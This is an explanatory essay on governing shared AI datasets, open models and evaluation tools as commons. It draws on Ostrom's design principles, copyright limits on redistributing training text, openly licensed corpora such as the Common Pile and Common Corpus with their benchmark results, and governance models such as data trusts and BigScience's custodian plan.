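# Governing shared AI datasets, open models and safety tools in the public interest

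## What turns a shared AI resource into a commons?

A commons is a shared resource whose users or contributors make and enforce the rules for it. The word comes from the English countryside. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) describes how a local lord owned the common land while villagers had rights to graze animals and gather firewood there, under sometimes quite sophisticated arrangements. Between about 1600 and 1800, wealthy landowners turned most of this land into fenced private property. Scholars have since applied the idea of a commons to fisheries, irrigation canals, free software and encyclopaedias, and more recently to artificial intelligence.

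In AI, the resources are what people need to build and check a model. Developers train a model on a dataset, a large collection of text, images or sound. Training uses computing power, or compute, and produces model weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Testers then run the model on sets of questions and use software tools to look for harmful behaviour. A single company may own all of these resources, but universities, volunteers, public bodies and firms can also hold some of them jointly. Someone then has to decide who may use the resource, who looks after it and who deals with abuse.

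Suppose that several thousand speakers of a minority language record themselves reading sentences aloud, and volunteers transcribe the recordings, creating a dataset that a developer could use to train speech-recognition software. The volunteers might post the files on a website without any rules and stop managing them. They might sell the files to a firm that licenses them to customers. A state language agency might take the files over and decide who gets a copy. Or the speakers and transcribers might form an association, elect a board, agree on terms of use and keep the master copy themselves. The files could be identical in all four cases, but only the association runs a commons. The files posted without rules are in open access, a state in which anyone may use a resource and no group governs its use.

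### Sorting goods by two tests

Economists classify goods by whether it is practical to keep users out and whether one person's use leaves less for others. The older textbook scheme had only private and public goods. In 1977, the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom replaced it with a grid of four types, which Hess and Ostrom (2007) apply to information in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*. Each cell in the grid below pairs their everyday examples with one from AI.

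| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to keep users out | Private goods: doughnuts, personal computers; an hour on an AI chip | Toll or club goods: journal subscriptions, day-care centres; a dataset behind a paid login |
| Hard to keep users out | Common-pool resources: irrigation systems, libraries; the bandwidth of a free download site | Public goods: sunsets, useful knowledge; a dataset that anyone can copy |

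The grid classifies resources only by their characteristics, so it has no cell for open access, which describes who is in charge. Writers confuse the two so often that Hess and Ostrom spent much of an earlier article, *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (2003), separating them. They point out that a common-pool resource may belong to a government, a company, a community or nobody. They also divide ownership into five rights: to enter (access), to take something away (extraction), to regulate and improve the resource (management), to decide who else may enter (exclusion), and to sell or lease the management and exclusion rights (alienation).

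When the speech dataset sits on the abandoned website, everyone in practice holds the rights of access and extraction, and nobody exercises the other three. The firm holds all five. The association could hold the first four and promise in its charter never to sell the dataset. Most communities that scholars call common-property regimes hold only these four rights, and field studies found that these are enough for people to invest in a resource over the long term.

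### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

The biologist Garrett Hardin made the best-known argument against commons in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He describes a pasture "open to all", where each herdsman considers adding one more animal. The herdsman keeps all the proceeds, which Hardin scores as nearly +1. The animal also wears down the grass, but all the herdsmen share that damage, so he bears only a fraction of −1. Because the sum is positive, every herdsman keeps adding animals.

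Suppose N herdsmen share the pasture, and each additional animal earns its owner 1 but does damage worth c to the group as a whole, split equally, where c is greater than 1. A herdsman who adds an animal alone gains 1 − c/N, which is positive if c is smaller than N. If all N add one, each ends up with 1 − c, which is a loss. With ten herdsmen and c = 2, a herdsman who adds an animal alone gains 0.8, but if everybody does it, each loses 1. The trap is that a herdsman who abstains while the other nine go ahead loses even more, 1.8.

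Hardin saw two solutions. The resource could be privately owned, or an authority could restrict its use through taxes, fines and allocated rights of entry, which Hardin called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Hardin also described a reverse case, which fits datasets better, in which people put something harmful into a shared resource. For example, a factory empties its waste into a river because cleaning the waste would cost the factory more than its share of the damage.

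These remedies do not include letting herdsmen write their own rules, and later theorists had a reason for leaving that out. A limit on grazing benefits every herdsman, including those who did nothing to bring it about, so each has an incentive to let others negotiate and police it. The theorists reasoned that people who cannot solve the original problem are unlikely to solve two more of the same kind.

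Elinor Ostrom's reply was mostly empirical. Her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* drew on irrigation systems, fisheries and forests whose users had solved all three problems, some of them for centuries. Hess and Ostrom later listed four mistakes in Hardin's story: he describes open access rather than a managed commons, his herdsmen barely communicate, he assumes that they care only about their immediate gain, and he offers only private ownership or government as solutions. His model still predicts well where nobody sets limits and users act independently, and the collapse of California's sardine fishery convinced many scholars of this. Hardin later narrowed his claim, writing in an article on Econlib, an economics website, that an "unmanaged" commons ends in ruin.

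State control has also failed. Many developing countries nationalised forests and waters that villagers had been managing, then lacked the money and staff to police them. The village rules had lost their legal force, so the result, as Hess and Ostrom recount, was open access in practice. The same could happen to the speech dataset if a language agency took it over and then lost its budget.

Ostrom found no specific rule that worked everywhere. The long-lived cases did share eight more general features, which she called design principles. Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance*, translate them for groups that share data. For the speech association they might look like this:

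1. Clear boundaries around the resource and the community: the association lists which recordings belong to the dataset and who counts as a member.
2. Rules that suit local conditions and match benefits to contributions: a company that downloads everything each week helps with the hosting, and a student does not have to.
3. A say in the rules for the people they affect: speakers vote on whether developers may use the recordings to imitate voices.
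4. Monitoring by members, or by people who answer to them: volunteers check new recordings for errors and look through the download logs.
5. Graduated sanctions: a developer who forgets to credit the dataset gets a reminder, and loses access only after repeated breaches.
6. Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes: a speaker who wants a recording removed can go to a small panel before going to court.
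7. Outside recognition of the right to self-organise: the law lets the association hold rights and enforce its licence.
8. Nested layers of organisation: each dialect group sets its own recording rules, while a federation runs the servers.

These principles describe what survived, and Hess and Ostrom warn against reading them as a recipe. They come from small, fairly homogeneous groups, and Hess and Ostrom leave open whether they carry over to large knowledge commons. The economist Diane Coyle (2020) raises the same concern in *Common governance of data*. She notes that Ostrom's villagers could watch one another and shame a cheat, whereas the data economy is so large that people must trust institutions instead. Monitoring and graduated sanctions look hard to apply to AI. An association can see who logs in to its server, but it is unlikely to see what an anonymous downloader does with a copy.

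### What runs out when copying is free

A thousand people can copy the speech dataset without degrading the original. Hess and Ostrom accept that most knowledge does not shrink with use and usually becomes more valuable when shared more widely. They base their case for treating it as a commons on what surrounds the knowledge. Their 2003 article separates three things that the word "information" can refer to: ideas, the artifacts that contain them, and the facilities that store the artifacts and make them available. For the speech dataset, the ideas are the facts about how people pronounce the language, the artifacts are the audio files, and the facility is the archive, including its servers and staff. Nobody can use up the ideas, and any number of people can use the files at once. But the archive can run out of bandwidth, money or volunteers, and time a volunteer spends correcting one transcript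 can't be spent on another.

*Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) reports figures from April 2025 by the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia. Crawlers, the programs that download web pages in bulk, accounted for 65 percent of the foundation's most expensive traffic, and bandwidth for downloads of images and other media had grown by 50 percent since January 2024. During spikes in traffic, the foundation had trouble serving human readers. The crawlers left the articles intact but used up server capacity, which is a common-pool resource in the strict sense as long as the site stays open to everyone.

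People can also stop contributing. Noroozian and colleagues cite research on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Six months after the release of ChatGPT, activity there had fallen by 25 percent relative to comparable forums in Russia and China, where people could not readily use the chatbot. The comparison is strong evidence that the chatbot caused the drop, though it doesn't measure the quality of the missing posts. A commons can also be polluted, like Hardin's river. Adding machine-written text to an open encyclopaedia takes almost no effort, but human editors have to find the errors in it, and small communities such as minority-language editors have the least time to do so. Williams observes that every successful project of this kind has some process for accepting or rejecting contributions, such as peer review in science. Large volumes of machine-written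 text wear down that process.

A shared dataset mainly needs rules about who maintains it and which contributions the group accepts, unlike a pasture, where the rules mainly govern what people take.

### Layers of AI and degrees of openness

People can share more than data. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) divides AI into five layers: data, compute (chips and data centres), models and their weights, knowledge and evaluation (including tests, documentation standards and software tools), and the energy that powers the rest.

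Sharing also comes in degrees, and the differences matter most for models. At the closed end, a developer keeps the weights and lets customers send requests through an interface. In a gated release, the developer gives the weights to approved parties under contract. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not its data and training code are public. A fully open model comes with its weights, training code, and either its training data or the means to rebuild that data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains definitions of open-source software, has set a standard for "open source AI" that requires code and detailed information about the training data as well as weights. But as Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) note in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future*, it does not require developers to release the datasets. Critics have described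 looser uses of the word "open" as openwashing.

Suppose a developer trains a speech recogniser partly on the minority-language recordings. If the model is open-weight, the speakers can run it on their own machines and adapt it to another dialect, but they cannot reliably tell from the weights alone which recordings went into it. If it is fully open, they can check, and someone with enough compute can train a new version without a recording whose speaker objected. Copies already in circulation would not change. Noroozian and colleagues do not consider "unlearning", the removal of particular material from a trained model, an effective form of redress once a developer has released the weights.

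### Is every layer of AI a commons?

Garrido-Merchán's paper is the most systematic attempt so far to apply Ostrom to AI. It sets the five layers against Ostrom's eight principles in a forty-cell grid and places institutions in the cells whose functions they perform. Ten types of institution recur. A data trust has a trustee with a legal duty to the people whose data it holds. A data cooperative belongs to its members, like a credit union. Volunteers contribute the data in some open datasets, and under Indigenous data sovereignty a people governs the data about itself. In a federated learning consortium, members such as hospitals train a shared model while each keeps its patients' records on its own systems. The other types are public compute pools, collaborations that release open weights, communities that maintain free software and standards, energy cooperatives, and public AI programmes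 that aim to span all five layers.

Garrido-Merchán then grades each cell on a four-point scale of maturity. Data comes out as the most evenly developed layer, helped by legal forms such as the trust and the cooperative that are much older than AI. Energy is the least developed layer, and graduated sanctions are the least developed function, since most groups can do little except expel an offender. The paper acknowledges that the grades are one scholar's qualitative judgement. It also concludes that durable commons span several layers, because a group that governs only one remains exposed at the others. For example, volunteers may own a dataset and still depend on a company for the compute to train anything with it. That dependence is real, but there is little evidence about durability. Ostrom derived her principles from institutions that had already lasted a long time, whereas several of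 the ten AI types, including the data trust and the data cooperative, have a proposal as their main example, and the working projects are young.

The paper's boldest claim is that every layer is "genuinely commons-like", because each is subtractable in some respect that matters for governance. Coyle's article contains the obvious objection that data can serve any number of users without depletion, so "commons" is a metaphor when applied to data, and Hardin's tragedy cannot occur. Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, accepts Hess and Ostrom's analogy but argues that the two kinds of commons differ fundamentally. On this view, a freely copied file is a public good, for which economists already have a theory.

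The objection is right about classification. Garrido-Merchán counts a resource as subtractable if too little upkeep degrades it, and by that standard a lighthouse is a commons too. The two tests put AI resources into different categories. Compute is rival, but it is also easy to meter and withhold, which makes it a private good. Released weights are a public good. Datasets are public goods hosted on common-pool servers. Of the files people share in AI, benchmarks come closest to Hardin's pasture because careless use depletes them. Once the questions enter training data, a high score no longer means much for anyone.

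Yet the type of good does not determine who should govern it. The association can run the speech dataset under its own rules whatever type of good the files are. Coyle takes much the same view. A patient learns nothing from a single heartbeat reading until someone compares it with other people's readings, so the value of data depends on relating people's data to one another, and individual ownership suits it badly. Coyle therefore considers Ostrom's principles the right starting point for governing data, after some reinterpretation.

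Free copying limits how far the rules reach, because the association cannot recall its recordings once it has published them. It still governs the next version, the servers and the terms of the licence, which can continue to apply to the copies. Williams gives the example of the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use and modify a program on condition that they release derivative works under the same licence. The licence does not ration use, but it does stop a company from turning a modified version into closed software.

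The abandoned website has no such terms and nobody to enforce them. Chandrasekhar and Ávila have this situation in mind when they object to calling open resources a commons. They argue that open licences guarantee that people can copy and modify a resource, but that a commons also needs lasting governance that gives the communities behind it a say over its direction and "red lines", and a share of the value it creates. Without that governance, large companies can use volunteers' work for free.

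Governance is part of the definition of a commons, but returning value to contributors is not. Hess and Ostrom insist that the term is neutral and that a commons can turn out well or badly. One whose contributors get nothing back is still a commons, though Ostrom's second principle suggests that it may not last. A commons doesn't have to be open either. Garrido-Merchán is inconsistent on this point, calling openness necessary for a data commons in one place and accepting elsewhere that an Indigenous community may restrict its data and still have a commons. The second position fits the theory better, since Ostrom's first principle requires a boundary. If the speakers vote to keep their elders' recordings within the community and publish only the rest, they are governing both the recordings they keep and those they publish.

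## Can a useful training dataset be built from material that may lawfully be shared?

A group that runs a shared dataset must be able to distribute copies, but most text on the web belongs to someone who has not agreed to that. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually train on this text anyway and do not share the collection. Since 2024, several groups have instead tried collecting only text whose owners permit copying or whose copyright has expired. They publish the collection and train a model on it to see how good the result is. So far, these models are respectable for their size but far behind the best ones.

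### Training on a text and passing it on

Copyright covers several acts separately, so the law can allow a developer to copy text to train a model and still forbid a steward, the body responsible for a shared dataset, from distributing that text. The developer copies the text onto its own machines, where customers normally never see it, while the steward gives the full text to other people, who could read it instead of buying it.

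American developers rely on fair use, which allows some copying without permission, depending partly on whether the use transforms the work and harms its market. In June 2025, a federal judge ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training language models on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic later agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion. The ruling does not allow developers to post the books online for others to train on. In the European Union, a 2019 directive lets people copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis) if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out in a machine-readable form. This exception does not allow them to publish the copies either.

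Faults in a public dataset are also easy to find. An author can search it for a particular book and take action against whoever hosts it, but can only guess what a private dataset contains. EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1*, a blog post by a nonprofit research group that publishes datasets, argues that dozens of lawsuits have barely changed what companies train on but have led them to disclose much less. Researchers at some companies told the group that lawsuits had prevented them from publishing their work on data. Companies also have a competitive reason to keep such work secret, so the lawsuits may not explain all of the decline in disclosure. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but an author cannot search a summary for a particular book.

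The legal doubt extends to model weights. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned (further trained) on 2,657 articles, of which only 1,431 had permissive licences. That model stayed private because it seemed unclear whether anyone may release such weights under an open licence. The released version was fine-tuned only on the permissively licensed articles.

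### The Pile and its withdrawal

EleutherAI experienced the risk of publishing a dataset firsthand. At the end of 2020 it released The Pile, 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, including research papers, forum posts, program code and books. It contained about 300 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. No developer had published a training dataset nearly as large before. Researchers also commonly used The Pile to compare model designs, because they could train a new design and a rival on the same text and rule out the data as the reason for a difference in scores.

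The Decoder, a news site, notes that much of The Pile was under copyright and that EleutherAI had included it without explicit permission. The most legally exposed part was Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. In August 2023, an anti-piracy group forced Books3 offline with a takedown notice under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the complete Pile also went offline.

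*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) lists other shared resources that have been withdrawn. The developer of GEITje, a Dutch language model, withdrew it after complaints about its training data. MATH, a widely used set of mathematics problems, was removed from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, after a takedown notice. The publisher of the image dataset LAION withdrew it for a time because it contained illegal images. After each removal, nobody could properly repeat earlier experiments that had used the resource.

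A takedown doesn't remove copies that people already have, though. Researchers were still training comparison models on The Pile in 2025. The withdrawal mainly hurt newcomers and people who wanted to stay within the law. Companies that had trained on the same books in private had no public dataset to withdraw.

### Building the Common Pile

EleutherAI's second attempt took two years and involved universities, Hugging Face, the Allen Institute for AI and others. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting eight terabytes of English-language text and code from 30 sources. With help from lawyers, the team adopted the Open Knowledge Foundation's standard, under which a work is open if anyone may use, study, modify and redistribute it for any purpose. The standard includes works in the public domain, which have no copyright, and works under two Creative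 Commons licences: CC BY, which requires only credit, and CC BY-SA, which also requires people to release adaptations on the same terms. It excludes works whose licences forbid commercial use or adaptation. No widely used open licence mentions AI, so the team relied on the general permission to use and modify. Someone who chose such a licence in 2010 may not have foreseen language models, but agreed to let others use the work in unforeseen ways.

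The sources include 6.3 million research papers, 6.7 million American court decisions, US patents going back to 1782, British parliamentary debates, old books and the chat logs of a free-software project. Program code makes up 63 percent of the eight terabytes, and most of it is poor or repetitive, so the total overstates the amount of useful material. The team discarded pages that were not in English, badly scanned books, toxic passages and low-quality code, and replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders. It also treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90 percent of their twenty-word sequences. About 1.8 terabytes remained, over a third of it patents.

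To decide how much of each source to use, the team trained a small model on each large source alone and compared the results. The model trained on patents did badly, so the final mixture uses only a quarter of them, while research papers and forum discussions appear six times. The team repeated sources partly because it wanted to train on a trillion tokens, and 1.8 terabytes is only about 460 billion tokens at roughly four bytes each.

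### Licences that turn out to be wrong

EleutherAI uses the term "licence laundering" for putting an open licence on someone else's work without permission, such as by copying pop lyrics onto a wiki and labelling the site CC BY. The label is invalid because people can't license rights they don't hold, so a dataset builder who trusts it also copies without permission. The EleutherAI team found whole wikis of this kind and removed them. It considered the problem so common on YouTube that it didn't use the site's licence labels as a general guide. Instead, it picked over 2,000 channels by hand that regularly publish original material, and transcribed 1.1 million of their videos with speech-recognition software.

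Honest mistakes in licensing are also common. People write contradictory notices such as "All rights reserved / CC-BY", or show their licence as an image that text-processing software misses. To find web pages for its dataset, the Common Pile team searched 52 snapshots from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web, for mentions of suitable licences, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand. Of these, 537 had a licence that covered all their text. On the rest, the licence might apply only to the photographs. An automatic search would have been wrong about nearly half of the sites, which suggests that this work still needs people.

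The team behind the Dutch project GPT-NL tried to improve the automatic search for licences. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records where on a page a licence appears, because a notice in the header or footer is more likely to cover the whole site than a link in the middle of an article. But some footers credit only the designer of the site's icons, so the team filtered the results again and checked them by hand.

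A dataset can also inherit a licensing error from another dataset. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a Tamil language model, reports that a Tamil translation of a well-known set of instructions carries the GPL licence, which allows commercial use. But the English original has a non-commercial licence, and its creators ask people to use models trained on it only for research. Someone who checks only the latest version's licence would miss these restrictions.

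People who agree on what a licence says may still disagree about whether it suits a training dataset. The Common Pile accepts CC BY-SA text, as does *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025), which gathers 154.56 billion tokens of German text from 41 sources. Van Oort and colleagues reject it because the law has not settled whether a model counts as an adaptation of its training text. If it does, the developer might have to release the model on share-alike terms, which many companies would not want. GPT-NL therefore excludes all of Wikipedia. Instead, the team turned Wikidata, a database of facts without copyright restrictions, into Dutch sentences and had a language model smooth them out. The team says the result still reads worse than human writing.

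### How good are the Comma models?

To test the dataset, Kandpal and colleagues trained two models called Comma, each with seven billion parameters (also called weights), one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. They compared them with models of about the same size trained on the same amounts of unlicensed text. The table gives results on exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), choosing a plausible continuation of an everyday scene (HellaSwag) and short programming tasks with ten attempts each (HumanEval), along with the average over eleven tests.

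| Model | Tokens read | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma 1T | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 |
| MPT | 1 trillion | 30.2 | 77.6 | 27.3 | 54.3 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 40.3 | 72.6 | 27.6 | 54.5 |
| Comma 2T | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
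| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

On average, the Comma models match their rivals. Comma 1T's lead comes from the two programming tests among the eleven, where it is far ahead. Over the other nine, it averages 58.9, about a point behind Llama 1, MPT and OpenLLaMA. On PIQA, a test of practical physical knowledge, it scores 70.8 against their 77 or 78. These results fit the models' training data. People release research papers and code under open licences, but seldom their blogs about hobbies, sports or home repairs, and models familiar with that sort of writing do better on the HellaSwag test.

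A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the data. The team trained otherwise identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The Common Pile's mixture beat every other openly licensed collection on every test, and The Pile on most of them. FineWeb, a heavily filtered collection of ordinary web pages, beat the Common Pile on most tests, scoring 48.2 on HellaSwag to the Common Pile's 39.9. EleutherAI attributes this to FineWeb's much larger starting pool, which let its builders keep only the best pages. If that is right, open datasets will improve as they grow. The missing blogs suggest that they also need a wider range of writing.

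All the comparison models except Qwen3 date from 2023 and 2024, and by late 2026 even Qwen3 is old. Its scores show how much training budgets have grown. Comma 2T's training already repeated some sources up to 16 times, so the Common Pile can't supply anything close to Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens. The experiment supports the claim that open text is about as good per token as the unlicensed text of a few years ago, at least for knowledge and code, but it doesn't show that anyone could build a leading model from open text.

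Two later efforts used smaller models. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduced TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on 169.5 billion tokens of the Common Pile. It did better than the other open models of its size in the comparison, but worse than the larger Comma models. In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) also changed the kind of data. They trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on 300 billion tokens from a different dataset. The model trained on MixtureVitae solved 53 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 6 percent for the one trained on the Comma data. On ten general tests, MixtureVitae led the other permissively licensed datasets on average. It also overtook FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb filtered for educational content, and came close to DCLM, another filtered web collection.

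Most of the gain in mathematics came from exercises and worked solutions. When Nguyen and colleagues left these out of a shorter training run, the score fell from 47 percent to 3 percent. The earlier open datasets may therefore have been held back more by a lack of practice material than by a lack of copyrighted prose. However, MixtureVitae is not strictly open. It includes government websites on the argument that copying them would be fair use, and it accepts some pages because they contain the name of an open licence. The Common Pile team found that this kind of search often failed. Other language models wrote much of the practice material, and although those models have permissive licences, this does not show that the text they were trained on was openly licensed.

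### Common Corpus and its different way of checking

The largest collection of openly licensed text is Common Corpus, which Langlais and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. The French company Pleias led the work. The collection contains just under two trillion tokens in 517 million documents. About 57 percent of the tokens are in the public domain, many of them in old books and newspapers that libraries have scanned. English accounts for just under half of Common Corpus, whereas the Common Pile is almost entirely English. French and German are the next largest languages, and nine languages have at least ten billion tokens each.

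Common Corpus relied more than Common Pile on what institutions declare about their collections. For example, it generally accepted a national library's statement that a set of newspapers was free of copyright. Where there was no such statement, it applied its own rules about the author's lifetime and the date of the work. For research papers, it used the licence field in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works. It also took transcripts of more than two million YouTube videos that uploaders had labelled CC BY, whereas Common Pile accepted that label only on channels it had selected.

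A wrong declaration about a collection can let in many documents that may not lawfully be shared, and a correct one can still miss exceptions, such as a modern preface in an old book. Whether a work is in the public domain also depends on the country. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* suggests that the Common Pile's methods may guard against wrongly assigned licences in a way that Common Corpus does not. The difference is one of degree, since the Common Pile team also relied on catalogues' licence information for most of its research papers. Its manual checks also exclude a lot of lawful material, because people can't check every small website and pages with valid licences in an unusual form are missed.

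Smaller projects can be more exact about rights. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of 294,369 Polish documents from before 1918, includes a table listing the basis of the rights for each document. Common Corpus also stores a licence with each document, so a cautious user can at least exclude a whole category of licence.

Pleias trained two models on the corpus, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters. On a test of grammar in many languages, the smaller one scored 0.774, ahead of comparable models from Google and others. On two reasoning tests where guessing gives 0.5, the larger model did little better, scoring 0.526 and 0.541, while Google's Gemma 3 1B scored about 0.59 on both. Langlais and colleagues call their models comparable to others of their size, which is fair for grammar but generous for reasoning. They acknowledge that the corpus is only large enough for small models. In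 the Common Pile team's experiment, Common Corpus was behind on every test, but all the tests were in English and half of the corpus is in other languages.

The main advantage of Common Corpus is that others can build on it without asking permission. Van Oort and colleagues used large parts of it for GPT-NL. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of how individual training texts affect a model, needed data that could be kept unchanged and shared with other researchers. It started from Common Corpus and released its own version with grammatical annotations, which nobody could lawfully have done with Books3.

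### Websites that shut out crawlers

An open licence permits people to copy a work, but it doesn't oblige anyone to make copying easy. Until July 2024, Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users publish under CC BY-SA, uploaded complete copies of its content to the Internet Archive, a digital library. Logged-in users can still download the content of individual sites, but many older questions are missing from these downloads. The Common Pile team therefore used copies that volunteers had uploaded in December 2024, and filled in missing questions from the last official release.

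The best-known measurements of such restrictions also date from 2024. As Langlais and colleagues report, a team led by Shayne Longpre examined C4, a widely used dataset of web pages. They found that 45 percent of it came from websites whose terms of service restricted crawling, and 5 percent was fully off limits to crawlers. The two figures differ so much partly because a site's terms often don't match its robots.txt file, which lists the pages that crawlers should avoid. The best-maintained sources were more likely than others to impose restrictions. These restrictions can also affect search engines and academic researchers, even though they didn't prompt them.

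In the EU, machine-readable opt-outs have legal force, but respecting all of them is hard. The directive doesn't prescribe a format, and van Oort and colleagues found no crawler that reliably recognises every version. Common Crawl follows robots.txt, but that may not be enough, so GPT-NL uses only Common Crawl pages that carry a suitable licence.

An opt-out only lets an owner refuse. In June 2025 Creative Commons, the nonprofit that writes the CC licences, proposed milder "preference signals", with which the holder of a collection could ask AI developers, for example, to give credit, contribute money or labour, or release the resulting system openly. Such a request can bind a developer only if the developer needs the holder's permission, which it does not if fair use or the European exception already allows the copying. Creative Commons therefore expects the signals to be legally binding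 in some cases and to work as social norms in others. A steward who wants to keep contributors' trust can choose to honour them, but a company that crawls in secret has little reason to. Langlais and colleagues count recording such preferences among the good practices they try to follow.

Opt-outs threaten open datasets less than they threaten ordinary web collections, because the sources of open datasets have already allowed reuse. The greater danger is that people who feel exploited will stop using open licences. There was no sign of that up to 2024. About half of the Common Pile's text, by size, is from 2020 or later, and the amount grew steadily throughout, but these figures predate most of the recent disputes.

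### Keeping part of the data private

Strict openness leaves smaller languages with much less useful training text. Common Corpus has about eight billion tokens of Dutch, and according to van Oort and colleagues most of it is some 140 years old. GPT-NL's builders therefore use two collections. The public one contains 36 billion tokens of newly gathered or generated Dutch, along with text in other languages and code. The private one contains material that copyright holders have licensed only to the project.

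Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser* reports that Norway's National Library released models trained partly on copyrighted newspapers on 10 August 2026, after the government provided money to compensate the publishers. Public bodies and companies may use the models freely. But permission to train on a newspaper does not include permission to republish it, so this kind of arrangement can produce a shared model from data that outsiders cannot inspect or train on again. That may well suit speakers of Norwegian or Dutch who need a model that handles today's language, but it won't suit researchers who want to know where the model's errors come from.

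## Who decides how a shared dataset is used?

Even when a group can legally share a dataset, someone has to decide who gets a copy, what recipients may do with it, how to handle complaints from contributors, and how these rules can change. One body can hold all four powers, or several can share them. Most projects use one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who admits users | Who sets the terms | Who hears complaints | Who can change the rules |
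|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted release | Nobody | The publisher, by choosing a licence | The publisher or hosting site | The publisher, for new versions |
| Tiered access by an institution | The institution's staff | The institution, within its agreements with data owners | The institution | The institution |
| Trust or cooperative | Trustees, or managers who answer to members | The trust's founding document, or the members | Trustees or a members' panel | Trustees within their mandate, or members by vote |
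| Community authority | A body the community recognises | The community | The same body | The community |

In all four, people who lose a dispute may still be able to go to court.

EleutherAI lets anyone download the Common Pile, but it still decides what goes into the next version. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, has run Common Voice in a similar way. Volunteers record themselves reading sentences aloud, and anyone may use the recordings. *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2024) describes Common Voice's work in Kinyarwanda, Kiswahili and Luganda, to which volunteers contributed almost 4,000 hours of audio. The volunteers choose whether to take part, but afterwards they have no special say over what developers do with their voices. Mozilla also runs the Data Collective, a platform meant to let people share a dataset while keeping ownership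 and control of it (Tarkowski, 2026, *NOODL. An experiment in equitable data licensing*).

Harvard's Institutional Books is an example of access through an institution. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) describes 242 billion tokens of text from the university library's collections. Google Books helped Harvard retrieve the volumes and cleared the way for their release, and Microsoft and OpenAI supported the work with unrestricted gifts. The books are in the public domain, but Harvard gives access only to people who accept its terms, an approach Tarkowski calls an experiment. Because no copyright remains, Harvard has to rely on a contract, which binds people who accept the terms but not someone who later finds a leaked copy.

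Some institutions avoid this problem by not handing out copies. Findata, the Finnish authority for health data, gives researchers permits to work in a secure computing environment called Kapseli. HathiTrust, a digital library run by universities, lets researchers analyse its collections by computer without giving them the books to read.

Trusts and cooperatives are rarer. Tarkowski and Warso note that the EU's Data Governance Act recognises and regulates data intermediaries, a category that includes both. Account holders at MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative founded in 2015, decide whether to share their records with a study and can also become voting members. Such a body would be hard to set up for the Common Pile or Common Corpus because nobody has a complete list of the authors who would be its members.

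### BigScience's plan for data custodians

BigScience was a year-long research workshop that began in May 2021, brought together more than a thousand people and trained the language model BLOOM. Its data governance group wanted the people behind the training text to keep some control over it, whichever country they lived in. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) sets out a plan that divides data governance among six roles.

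A newspaper that owns its articles is a rights-holder, and when it shares them it also becomes a data provider. Its contract with a data host, preferably one in a similar legal and social setting, states what others may do with the articles. The host then signs contracts that pass these restrictions on to data modellers, the developers who train on the text. Modellers must not give their copies to anyone else, and may have to download a fresh version after a fixed period so that deleted articles do not remain in old copies. A person who finds private information about herself in the text can complain to the host, which has to remove it.

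A stewardship organisation sits above the other parties and gives them all a place to meet. It offers a standard contract to providers who cannot afford lawyers, and sorts everyone else's licences into categories so that a host can combine them. Data helpers, who include lawyers and advocacy groups, advise it. The stewardship organisation isn't a party to any of the contracts, so the hosts and providers would presumably have to enforce them.

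BigScience carried out only part of this plan. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that there was too little time before training to fully establish the international organisation. The team did ask some providers for explicit permission, including the newspaper Le Monde and the Allen Institute for AI, which manages a large collection of research papers. It also kept the sources separate until late in the processing so it could follow the terms for each one. The resulting collection, ROOTS, contains 498 datasets totalling 1.6 terabytes in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. After considering licences, privacy and its agreements with custodians, the team decided it could distribute 223 of the datasets, or 45 percent. Researchers who needed the rest could apply to join the project's continuing work on the data.

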